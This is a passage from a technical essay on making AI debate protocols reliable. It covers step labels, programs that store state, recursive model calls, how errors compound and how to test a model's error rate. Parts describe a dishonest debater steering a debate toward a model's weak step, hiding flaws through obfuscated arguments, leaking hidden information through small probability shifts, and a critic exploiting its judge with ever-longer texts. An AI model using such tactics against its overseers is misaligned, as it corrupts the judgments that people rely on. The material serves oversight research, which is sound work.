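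Labels can also show which earlier entries a step depends on. In a transcript that lists only changes, event 6 might read "E to room 1 (E was placed by event 4), D to room 3 (D was placed by event 3)". A debater who objects to this entry in a full-transcript debate can copy all three step numbers (6, 4 and 3) from one line.

Labels add only a few tokens per line. The best evidence for them comes from the 2024 experiments on running parity, in which matching labels let models find bits well beyond the training length. In Lee's tests, two 4-billion-parameter models read the room-swap documents in chunks of 50 lines and returned a numbered list of swaps. At 1,000 swaps, both models at first failed because they changed the line numbers in one of the chunks. Telling them which lines the chunk contained, and to keep the original numbers, fixed this. Each model then solved three of the five longest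 documents. Every document had numbered lines, so the test does not measure how much the numbers helped.

A program should add the step labels and check that none is missing or repeated, so that a dishonest debater cannot use the same number twice. In a prose argument, the designer has to decide before the debate starts where each step begins, or the debaters may disagree about which sentence is step 12. Labels help only with looking up state that was recorded.

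### Keeping the state in a program

A computer program can store states and retrieve them by number without error. If the events have a fixed format, the task doesn't require a language model. Lee wrote a short text-matching rule that extracted the two names from each line of the room-swap documents, and a program that applied the swaps. Together, the rule and the program solved all 15 documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps.

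When the wording varies, a model can read the events while the program computes the state. Lee calls this setup an exact-state layer. The program numbers the 120 possible rearrangements and stores a table that gives the result of applying any two in sequence. The model outputs the rearrangement each event makes, and the program combines them in order using the table. The program uses only whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot build up.

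Seven models answered the five documents with 1,000 swaps twice, once by reasoning alone and once by extracting the swaps for the program. With the program, all seven solved every document, including the four that had solved none by reasoning alone. The program saved time and money for the two models that could already do the task reliably.

| Model | Time by reasoning alone | Time with the program | Cost by reasoning alone | Cost with the program |
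|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 136 seconds | 10 seconds | $0.33 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 314 seconds | 28 seconds | $0.20 | $0.11 |

Much of the time saved came from reading the chunks in parallel. Reading them one after another would have taken Sonnet about 83 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol about 151 seconds.

A model can also write the program itself. On the harder problems in Lee's retest of the state-tracking benchmark, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna solved at most 4 of 30 by reasoning alone. With a tool for running code, they solved between 24 and 27.

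Once a program of this kind has saved every state, the judge can use it to answer any question about step i and no longer needs the debaters to report midpoint states. The debaters can still disagree about whether the model read an event correctly, but a judge can check that by reading one line. This works only if the judge trusts the program. If a debater wrote it, the other debater may challenge the program too.

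Reading events is the weak point because a single misread swap usually makes every later state wrong. In one of Lee's runs, a small model trained to read events misread only event 278 of 43,687, and all 43,410 states from there on were wrong. In an early test, skipping events that the model was unsure about cut the share of correct final states from 80.2% to at most 1.5%.

When the model's confidence is low, Lee's program can instead keep several possible states until later information rules some of them out. In a replay of 24 reading errors, the program never presented a wrong state as certain. Without such later information, however, it could not give a certain answer at 74% or more of the steps in long documents. The method also depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong, and Lee found one further error made with high confidence.

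Tools can help a model whose own memory is limited. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) studied state-space models, which keep a summary of fixed size. They prove that such a model must fail at sufficiently long tasks if the number of likely outputs keeps growing with the length, as it does in addition. This is because a fixed memory has a limited number of states and can therefore lead to only a limited number of outputs. Neither written reasoning nor a single use of a tool removes this limit. With unlimited tool use and suitable training examples, however, the model can learn any task that a computer can feasibly carry out, at any length.

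In their experiments, the tool was a memory with pointers that the model could move one place at a time. To add two numbers, the model read the digit under each pointer, wrote down the sum and the carry, and moved both pointers left. A Mamba model trained on numbers of up to five digits could add numbers with 1,000 digits. It never had to specify a position, because the next digit was always one move away. A designer could offer a debater similar commands for moving to the next or previous entry of a transcript.

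The training examples showed exactly how to use the tool for each task, and the improvement varied and was smaller for the Towers of Hanoi. The theorem about fixed memory also does not apply to ordinary transformers, which can attend to their whole input. For them, the argument for such a tool depends on the evidence about lookup by position.

### Giving each call only what it needs

A long record contains much that is irrelevant to the current question. A system can leave out this material by giving each subproblem to a new call of the same model, which receives only that subproblem and returns only its answer. The new call can make further calls. Amplification and cross-examination both rely on such isolated calls.

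*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes how much this saves. Suppose no call can see more than S tokens. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence can then carry out at most about S² steps of computation. If calls can be nested to any depth, the number of possible steps grows exponentially with S. If the depth is fixed, isolated calls are no more powerful than a single sequence that the model periodically summarizes.

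In their proof, each call receives the original input, the number of a step in the computation, and a position in the machine's memory. This is very close to a step query. In the room-swap example, a call to find who is in room 3 after event 6 would look up that swap and make a new call to find who was in room 1 after event 5. Further calls would go back one event at a time to the starting order.

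Each call has to find one event by its number and decide which room to ask about next, so the chain of calls is as long as the transcript. The calls can also multiply when a step depends on several earlier results, unless the system saves and reuses answers. If a subproblem requires reading a long input, its call still needs enough context for that input, so isolating the subproblem does not help to find a fact hidden in a long document.

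Isolated calls may also change what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adds 1 to get 7. One model saw the entire written calculation at every step, while the other saw only the subproblem it was working on. Both trained on the same calculations, which were up to 595 tokens long.

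| Length of the calculation | Isolated calls | Ordinary written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The two methods were equally accurate at the lengths seen in training. On longer calculations, the accuracy of ordinary written reasoning soon fell to about 10%, the level of guessing a digit at random. Isolated calls lost accuracy mainly at the greatest lengths, where some subproblems were also longer than any in training.

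Yang and colleagues argue that a model that sees everything can learn the shortcut of copying the result of an inner calculation as its final answer, if the two often match in the training examples. A model with isolated calls never sees that result. They also prove that ordinary written reasoning can always imitate isolated calls with little extra machinery, so the difference is in which rule the model learns during training.

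One of their theorems is relevant to cross-examination. Suppose a learner that reads the whole calculation finds a rule that fits the training examples and is simpler than any rule using only the current subproblem. That rule must fail on at least one training subproblem when it appears by itself. A debater trained only on complete transcripts could therefore answer a question correctly during the debate while an isolated copy of it gets the same question wrong. The judge might mistake this inconsistency for dishonesty. A designer who plans to use isolated copies should include isolated questions in the training.

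*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for using existing models on very long inputs. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and its beginning. The model then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to further model calls. Such code can retrieve the sixth line of a record directly, so the model does not have to find the line by attention.

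The benefit was greatest when an answer depended on most of the input. One test required models to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1% by itself, 58% when it could call a smaller model on pieces of the input, and 76% when the calls could be nested three levels deep. The average cost rose from $0.16 to $0.39 per question.

More levels did not always help. On a task of classifying and counting the entries in a long list, Qwen3-Coder scored 48% with one level of calls and 26% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in the model's code, which spread when the calls also had to write code.

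In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.

| Task | Model | No calls | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact in a long text | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Find one fact in a long text | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Classify and count entries | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Classify and count entries | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

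A second level lowered the score in three of the four cases and left the other unchanged. It also made the system much slower. DeepSeek alone took 3.6 seconds to find a fact, compared with 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two. In one case, Wang asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and the system returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

These differences are uncertain because Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's score of 0% is also misleading, since the model found the answers but did not give them in the required format. Even so, both studies suggest that nested calls help only if the model can reliably write the calls and return clean answers. They can do more harm than good when the task is to find a single fact.

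Performance also depends on who decides how to split the problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% with Zhang and colleagues' system, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 5.6%. When the instructions included hints on how to split the problems, it solved 65.6% overall and 32% of the mathematics problems. An oversight protocol such as bisection debate specifies the split in advance, which should make isolated calls more reliable.

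### Do tools make the problem moot?

AI agents already use tools to carry out long pieces of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organization METR reported that public models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. A designer might reasonably ask why it matters whether such an agent can find the sixth entry in a list without help.

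The objection is largely right for states that a program can store. A text-matching rule and a few lines of code can track 1,000 swaps, so a debater should not have to follow them from memory. A designer who can define the state should do so, and should use the model only to read events that the program cannot.

But an agent can complete a task and still give an incorrect account of its steps. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes an experiment in which a small model had to decide whether a player could force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Using ordinary written reasoning, the model gave the right answer about 97% of the time, but only about 82% of its answers came with a valid proof. A judge who relied on the written steps would have been misled more often than the 97% accuracy suggests.

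A program is also limited to storing what someone has defined, and events described in ordinary language are often ambiguous. Lee tested this on comments from public software projects, such as "moving this to the next release", which may or may not identify the release. A model trained for this task correctly predicted the recorded change for 68.8% of the comments, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how often each value occurred. When restricted to answers with very high confidence, the model made no mistakes but answered only 22 of 500 questions.

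In free conversation, the external record made the answers worse. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7% on questions about the current state without the record and 86.0% with it. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that reasoning in general is often too imprecise to turn into a tool.

Debates about human judgments are harder still. In the example of caffeine and learning, a program can record which studies the debaters have excluded and the probability they gave each judgment, but it cannot determine whether a methodological flaw is serious or how much a doubt about one study should affect the reading of the next. Two careful people might disagree about which earlier points still matter at step 40, which would leave a bisection debate without an agreed state. A designer can keep a labeled record of the judgments, but would need a protocol based on probabilities or on objections to particular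 entries.

### Which option suits which state

| Kind of state | Example | What to use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and fully defined, with events in a fixed format | Room swaps, account balances | A parser and a program | The program applies the wrong rules |
| Small and fully defined, with events in varied wording | Meeting notes that say who is responsible for each task | A model that extracts labeled events for a program | One misread event makes later states wrong |
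| Large but fully defined | A software project | A program that saves every version under a label | The disputed part is too long for the judge to read |
| Clear to a reader but hard to define in advance | What each party to a negotiation has conceded so far | States written in words, with labels added by a program | A written state leaves out something that matters later |
| Made up of self-contained parts | A nested calculation, a search through separate cases | Isolated calls, with the split specified in advance | A call lacks information it needs or returns a malformed answer |
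| No agreed state | Whether a body of research supports a conclusion | A labeled record of judgments and a protocol that does not ask for states | People disagree about the individual judgments |

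## How wrong answers about a step change the result

Labels, stored states and isolated calls make step queries easier, but some answers will still be wrong. A single wrong answer overturns the result in some schemes and hardly affects it in others.

### How errors add up

In a bisection debate over T steps, the honest side has to answer about log₂ T queries, and one wrong answer is enough to lose. An honest A that misstates a midpoint must then defend a false half. An honest B that picks the wrong half against a lying A leaves a true claim, which A can defend truthfully. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the opponent exploits every slip. The honest side then gets through the debate unharmed with probability

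(1 − ε)^(log₂ T)

| Error per query | T = 1,024 (10 queries) | T = 1,048,576 (20 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

Training can still work with imperfect debates if A wins more often by being honest than by lying. An honest A wins with the probability in the table, and a lying A wins whenever an honest B makes an error. With a 5% error rate and 1,024 steps, an honest A wins 59.9% of the time and a lying A wins 40.1%, so A does better by telling the truth. With a million steps, those figures become 35.8% and 64.2%, and training would reward lying. At a 5% error rate, honesty is the better strategy for up to 13 rounds, or about 8,000 steps. At 1%, it is better for up to 68 rounds, far more than any real transcript needs.

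The formula treats ε as fixed, although lookup errors usually become more common as a transcript gets longer. It also leaves out mistakes in the record itself. A debater has to run the whole computation to produce the record, and a mistake at any step makes the record wrong. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.01%, a record of 1,024 steps is free of errors 90.3% of the time. At 1% per step, it is free of errors about once in 30,000 runs.

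The full-transcript protocol requires less of B and more of A. To object to an entry that depends on two earlier ones, B has to give three step numbers. B gets all three right 97.0% of the time at 1% error per number, and 85.7% of the time at 5%. But an honest A has to write 1,024 correct entries, and any mistake gives B a valid objection.

In stochastic debate, B decides at every step whether to object. Suppose step 700 is the first false one, and B wrongly objects to one correct step in a thousand. B then reaches step 700 without a wrong objection only 49.7% of the time.

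Every sub-answer in an amplification tree can matter, because no opponent narrows the dispute to one path. If an answer needs 32 sub-answers and each is 99% reliable, all of them are right 72.5% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require each sub-answer to be 99.84% reliable.

The same loss can build up during training, one level at a time. If each answer depends on two from the level below, a 1% error rate at the bottom grows to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.7%, 14.9% and 27.5% over the next five levels, even if the model imitates its training answers perfectly. In the permutation experiments of Christiano and colleagues, this growth stayed small because the model answered the lowest level almost perfectly before the next level depended on it.

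### What repetition and voting can repair

Random errors are easy to correct. If a debater answers each query three times and the system takes the majority, the result is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, where ε is the error rate of a single answer. This reduces an error rate of 5% to 0.7% and raises the honest side's chance of answering ten queries correctly from 59.9% to 93.0%. With five answers per query, that chance is 98.8%.

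Repeating whole debates works much less well. Three debates of ten queries also take 30 answers, but the majority verdict is right only 64.6% of the time, because one wrong answer still makes a whole debate's result wrong. A majority verdict that is right 95% of the time would take nearly 70 debates.

These calculations assume that the copies make different mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N models that are each right with probability p:

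p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here, r is the average correlation between two models' correctness. If r is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters, N, grows. If r is 0.5, fifteen voters reduce the variance less than two independent voters would, and the same is true of any number of voters.

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so adding another accurate model to a vote may help little.

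Voting has worked better on school mathematics. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points and attributes it to wrong solutions failing in different places.

None of these tests required models to identify positions in a sequence. The position-curse experiments give some reason to expect shared errors on such tasks, because one model answered backward questions with the same few positions, regardless of which one was specified. Copies of that model would probably agree on a wrong answer.

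A systematic error is also more dangerous than its frequency suggests, because an opponent can steer the debate towards it. Suppose an honest A always misstates the state after event 3 of the eight room swaps. A first gives the correct state after event 4, and a dishonest B names the first half. A then gives the correct state after event 2, and B names the second half of those four events. A must now give the state after event 3.

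B can steer the debate to any step of a longer transcript in the same way. With 1,024 steps there are 1,023 possible midpoints, so a debater with one weak position is 99.9% accurate and could still lose every debate. Voting among identical copies does not help. Splitting the intervals at random points does not help either, because B can keep the weak step inside the disputed interval until no other midpoint is left. A lying A can also steer an honest B, because B chooses a half based on whether A's midpoint state is true.

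Some weaknesses can affect a debate without anyone steering it toward them. The first query in a debate over 1,024 steps always concerns step 512, so a model that fails in the middle of long lists would get that query wrong.

Voting helps against such errors only if the copies fail in different places. A designer could, for example, have one copy read the transcript after 50 lines of padding and another read it in separate chunks. If one copy then misreads a position, the others may still read it correctly. This won't help if the wording of an event causes the mistake, because all the copies read the same wording.

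### Slips, misplaced errors and misread steps

A wrong verdict can have several causes that look alike from outside.

| What goes wrong | Example | Result | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest debater makes a slip | A has the right state after event 4 but swaps two letters when writing it | A has to defend a false half | Repeating the query, or having a program copy the saved state |
| A debater cannot give the location of an error it has recognized | B sees that entry 6 is wrong but reports entry 7 | The judge checks a correct step and rules for A | Labels, or quoting the wrong entry |
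| The judge misreads the step | The judge swaps the wrong two rooms | The verdict is wrong although both debaters reported the step accurately | Simpler steps, a program, or several judges |

The second failure resembles the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. But in that problem, nobody, including A, can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation.

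Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate uses the example of a number x that is the product of two large primes. Debater A claims that x is prime, but a fast test shows both debaters that it is not, without revealing the factors. A then divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If x is 8,051, debater B can work out that it equals 83 × 97 and name the interval containing 83. If x is as large as the numbers used in RSA encryption, no known method finds the factors in a feasible time, so B can only guess the interval. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

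Labels fix misnumbered entries, but neither labels nor training on position questions helps with an obfuscated argument. Making A write out every step does help, because B can then check each one separately. If B identifies a mistake when given the entry alone but misses it when searching the transcript, the difficulty comes from the search rather than the argument.

Prover-estimator debate avoids both problems by letting B divide its uncertainty among the parts. Suppose one of ten parts is false and B can't tell which. B can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The part A chooses next is probably true, so B's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If A hides the flaw among ten parts again, B's estimate is off by at most 1 point. A's reward depends on the size of B's error, so A gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

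The judge in a bisection debate checks only one step, so a judge who misreads 1% of steps at random gets about 1% of debates wrong, however long they are. But if the judge regularly misreads one kind of step, a lying A can make its false step one of that kind.

When model judges err, they seem more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In 14 of the 20 test settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted.

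Adding judges may help if the judges are human. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When similar judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one. This effect reversed in more diverse panels.

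### When a conclusion survives wrong answers

Many conclusions do not depend on every piece of evidence. Debate theory has two main ways of measuring this.

Stochastic debate uses the K-Lipschitz condition, which requires that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability that the whole computation answers yes changes by less than K · δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that K is at most proportional to the number of steps T. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

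Prover-estimator debate requires ρ-stability. If the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ · δ, even if the errors occur together in the most harmful way.

The majority result among studies of a drug meets both conditions. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that the drug works. At least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to change the majority. The errors are most harmful when the 17 are chosen at random, because each positive study is then wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, while the conclusion is always wrong. ρ is therefore 66/17, or about 3.9. The claim that all 99 steps of a calculation are correct is far more fragile. A single mistake at a randomly chosen step makes each step wrong with probability 1/99 and the conclusion always wrong, so ρ is 99.

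| | Most of 99 studies support the claim (66 do) | All 99 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers needed to overturn the conclusion | 17 | 1 |
| ρ | 3.9 | 99 |
| Chance that the conclusion survives random errors in 5% of answers | Over 99.9999% | 0.6% |

K behaves similarly. It is about 3 for a majority vote over 99 independent judgments that are each positive three times in four, but it can reach 99 for a conclusion that requires all 99 to be positive.

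Exact state tracking belongs in the right-hand column. If a model skips one room swap and makes no other mistake, two of the five people end up in the wrong rooms. If it makes the swap but gets one of the two rooms wrong, three people do, and if it gets both wrong, four do. The error remains however many correct swaps follow, and only another mistake could undo it.

K is therefore roughly T for the complete final state. With 1,024 swaps, K² is about a million, so stochastic debate would need far more human judgments than checking every swap once. Asking about only one person barely helps, because a single misread room still changes the answer for three people out of five. For prover-estimator debate, ρ is 2 at each halving, which multiplies to 1,024 over ten levels.

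Bisection and full-transcript debate require neither condition, so they can handle computations where every step matters. But they need exact answers about particular steps. A designer should therefore find out how fragile the conclusion is before choosing a protocol.

#### The October 2026 protocol

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, B wins if it can show that ρ exceeds a set limit, and otherwise picks a part at random. If A's original answer is wrong, then whatever strategy A uses, B catches A with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels.

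With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are almost a million final questions. If ρ is 4 at each level, B still catches a false claim at least once in 64 attempts on average, and about 300 debates are enough for a 99% chance of catching it. A chain of 1,024 steps needs about 4,700 debates for the same chance.

The rule against sensitive arguments also excludes some true claims. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, one wrong paper would overturn it. ρ is then 50, so A loses under a low limit on ρ even if its count is right.

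The guarantee for an honest A assumes that it answers every part correctly. Suppose instead that A is wrong about 3 of the 66 studies it counts as positive. The conclusion is still right, but B, choosing a study at random, finds a mistake 4.5% of the time. An A whose conclusion is false must be wrong about at least 17 studies, so B finds a mistake at least 25.8% of the time. The designer can distinguish the two cases by repeating the debate and counting A's losses, rather than rejecting the claim after the first loss.

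This becomes harder with more levels. With three levels and ρ = 4, a lying A may lose only 1.6% of debates, so an honest A has to lose clearly less often. In general, an honest debater's error rate has to stay well below 1/ρ^d, which is 1/T for a chain of T steps. Staying below that limit is hardly easier than producing a perfect record.

#### Spot checks and redundancy

*How to Avoid Debate* applies similar reasoning to a single model. It calls a computation robust if changing a small share of the answers cannot change the result. In the studies example, more than a sixth of the answers have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. An overseer who checks 26 answers at random then has a 99% chance of finding a mistake if the conclusion is false, whether there are 99 studies or 99,000. The actual protocol is more complicated because it must also verify that the model asked the right questions.

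This approach fails if the result depends on every answer. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-model protocol can handle every computation that relies on black-box judgments. Intuitively, the overseer would have to check each judgment.

A designer can sometimes make a fragile task more robust. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. For room swaps, an independent roll call after every 50 events would help more, because a misread event could affect only the states before the next roll call. K for the final state would fall from about T to at most 50.

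### The margin for error as a hidden channel

The margin for error also leaves a debater room to pass on unrelated information. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame. The verdict is right, but the debater has also influenced what the judge believes about the cause, which was not part of the question.

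In stochastic debate, A can signal a hidden fact by shifting its probabilities. This hardly changes its chance of winning as long as each shift is below 1/(16d), where d = 150K. With K = 1, the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

The information that A reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until it covers a substantial share of the hidden fact. Ignoring constant factors, the largest shift in this range would need about six million rounds to reach that point, while a shift of five percentage points would need only about 400. The theory's strict margins therefore keep this channel slow, but the looser margins of a practical scheme would not.

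The proposed check averages A's deviations over the last W rounds. It can detect a persistent shift as small as about 1/(d√W), so a 100-round window catches shifts a tenth the size of those a one-round check can catch. But a debater that varied the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern could keep the average near zero, and an honest model with a consistent bias could fail the check. Holland and colleagues prove these results for idealized debaters and do not test language models.

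### Experiments with trained and prompted debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. The prover, A, split the claim that a particular answer was correct into smaller claims, and larger commercial models judged the last of these in place of a person.

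Training ran for up to 100 rounds. B learned every round from the difference between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts, and A learned from its rewards every fifth round. B's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. A's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely differed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, A's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and B's probabilities stayed close to 50% although it had the passage in its input.

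Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and they argue that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence is weak. A had at most 20 updates in the main experiment, so it may have stayed the same only because it had hardly trained. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed, but the larger one completed only 120 rounds in four days, and both are small for questions about long passages. The debates were also shallow, and none tested obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a weak B cannot simply learn the reliable probabilities that the theory assumes.

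A much larger experiment had better results with a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model, kept fixed during training, acted as judge. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without the critic, when the model writing solutions increasingly learned to persuade it of wrong answers.

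Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer texts, and it won on almost every problem until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake.

The judge in this experiment decided whether the final answer was correct, and the critic did not have to name a step. A critic could therefore win against a wrong solution by objecting to a step that did not contain the error. The same objection would lose in the full-transcript protocol.

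Earlier experiments did not use step queries either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes two from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the source text. Kenton and colleagues found no consistent benefit over direct answers when the debaters had no text that the judges could not see. In both, the debaters argued for competing answers in ordinary prose and did not have to give the state at a numbered step or identify a wrong step by its number.

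The 2026 study of human and model judges used the same general approach, with three turns of at most 100 words per debater. The results of these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often step queries go wrong. To use the calculations above, a designer has to measure ε directly, with the same model, transcript format and transcript lengths as the debate.

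## Testing a model before relying on its answers

Suppose a designer plans to run bisection debates over transcripts of 1,024 room swaps, with one model playing both debaters. The designer needs to test how often the model gets a step query wrong, and why. A model that cannot find an entry may only need labels, while one that cannot combine swaps needs written reasoning or a program.

### A test procedure

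1. Write down every step query that the scheme will make. Here A has to give the state after event 512, then after event 256 or 768, and so on, and B has to compare A's states with its own record. Note whether the answer to each query will be in the model's input.
2. Have a program generate transcripts with known states at, below and above the planned length, for example 1,024, 256 and 4,096 swaps. For error-location queries, the program should plant some mistakes that stay in one entry and some that later entries carry forward.
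3. Ask each kind of query in the words the debate will use, with a new transcript for every trial.
4. Vary the position of the entry, the direction of counting and the wording of the events.
5. Run the test with and without written reasoning, and with and without tools, under the token limits of the real debate. Count answers that hit the limit separately from wrong answers.
6. Add control questions that each test one part of the task.

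| Control | Example | If the model passes this but fails the step query |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many events are there? | It can measure the list but cannot use a position to find an entry |
| Lookup by content | What state stands beside the label "Event 512"? | It can read the record, so labels may be enough |
| One update | The state is DBECA and rooms 1 and 3 swap. What is the next state? | It knows the rule but cannot find the events or combine them |

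The counting control is the one that Zhang and colleagues used in the position-curse experiments.

The designer should also score lazy strategies that ignore the events, such as Lee's answer "nobody moved". This can also expose a flaw in the test. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must track the number of coins in many piles. In the first version, every pile was equally likely to gain or lose a coin, so repeating the starting number was a very good guess. They then gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

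Wording needs particular care because published scores may come from a favorable format. For example, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports open models' best scores across six formats. A designer needs the score in the format that the debaters will read.

### The pass mark and the number of trials

By the formula in the previous section, a debate with ten queries is free of errors at least 95% of the time if the error rate per query, ε, is at most about 0.51%.

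It takes many trials to show that ε is this low. A model answers n queries without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^n. The test should be long enough that a model right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε

If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.51% takes about 590 trials without an error.

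The same calculation gives the requirements of other schemes, again for a 95% chance that no error occurs.

| What has to go right | Highest error rate | Trials without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 step numbers in one objection | 1.7% | About 180 |
| 10 queries in a bisection debate over 1,024 steps | 0.51% | About 590 |
| 20 queries in a bisection debate over a million steps | 0.26% | About 1,170 |
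| 32 sub-answers in an amplification tree | 0.16% | About 1,870 |
| 1,024 entries in a full transcript | 0.005% | About 60,000 |

For long transcripts, it is easier to count each complete transcript as one trial. By the same formula, 59 flawless transcripts are enough to show a 95% success rate. The designer could run 59 mock debates of ten queries each, which takes the same 590 answers, and the result would hold even if errors within a debate tend to occur together. Testing queries separately is better for finding which kind of question causes errors.

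A model that makes no errors in only 50 trials could still have an error rate of 6%, and at that rate only 54% of ten-query debates would be free of errors. A small test is still useful for discarding models that obviously fail, so the designer can save the full number of trials for the conditions that will occur in the debate. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 58 cents per document in Lee's tests. At that rate, 590 trials of following 1,000 swaps would cost about $340.

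Requiring a perfect score can also fail a good model. A model with an error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the acceptable rate, would make at least one mistake in 590 trials, and so fail, about 45% of the time. If the test allows one mistake, it needs about 930 trials, but the same model would fail only 24% of the time.

Lee ran into this problem with the small event-reading model that misread event 278. The model had previously read every event correctly in 299 long inputs, the minimum for showing a 99% success rate. In a second set of 299 inputs on another machine, that single misreading made it fail the test. Lee then ran a separate test of 473 inputs, a number chosen to allow one failure, and the model got 472 right. Lee fixed the random seeds for each set in advance and reported the sets separately. Adding trials to a failed test until it passes could lead to approving a model that is not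 good enough. The second run is also a reason to repeat the test on the system that will run the debates, although Lee could not determine whether the change of machine caused the error.

An average over random positions is not enough either, because an opponent can steer a bisection debate towards a weak step. If a model always fails at one of the 1,023 possible midpoints, 590 trials at random positions have a 56% chance of missing it. Testing every midpoint once would expose such a fault and takes fewer than twice as many trials.

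### What different failures suggest

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers bunch on a few positions | The model is not using the step number | Label the entries |
| Accuracy dips in the middle | Similar entries interfere, or the model favors the ends of its input | Move the same entry to the end, or surround it with unrelated text |
| Accuracy falls sharply beyond a certain length | The training transcripts were shorter, or the answers hit a token limit | Raise the limit, then train on longer transcripts |
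| Accuracy is high for one swap but at chance for many | The model cannot combine the swaps in one pass | Allow written reasoning, or supply a recent state |

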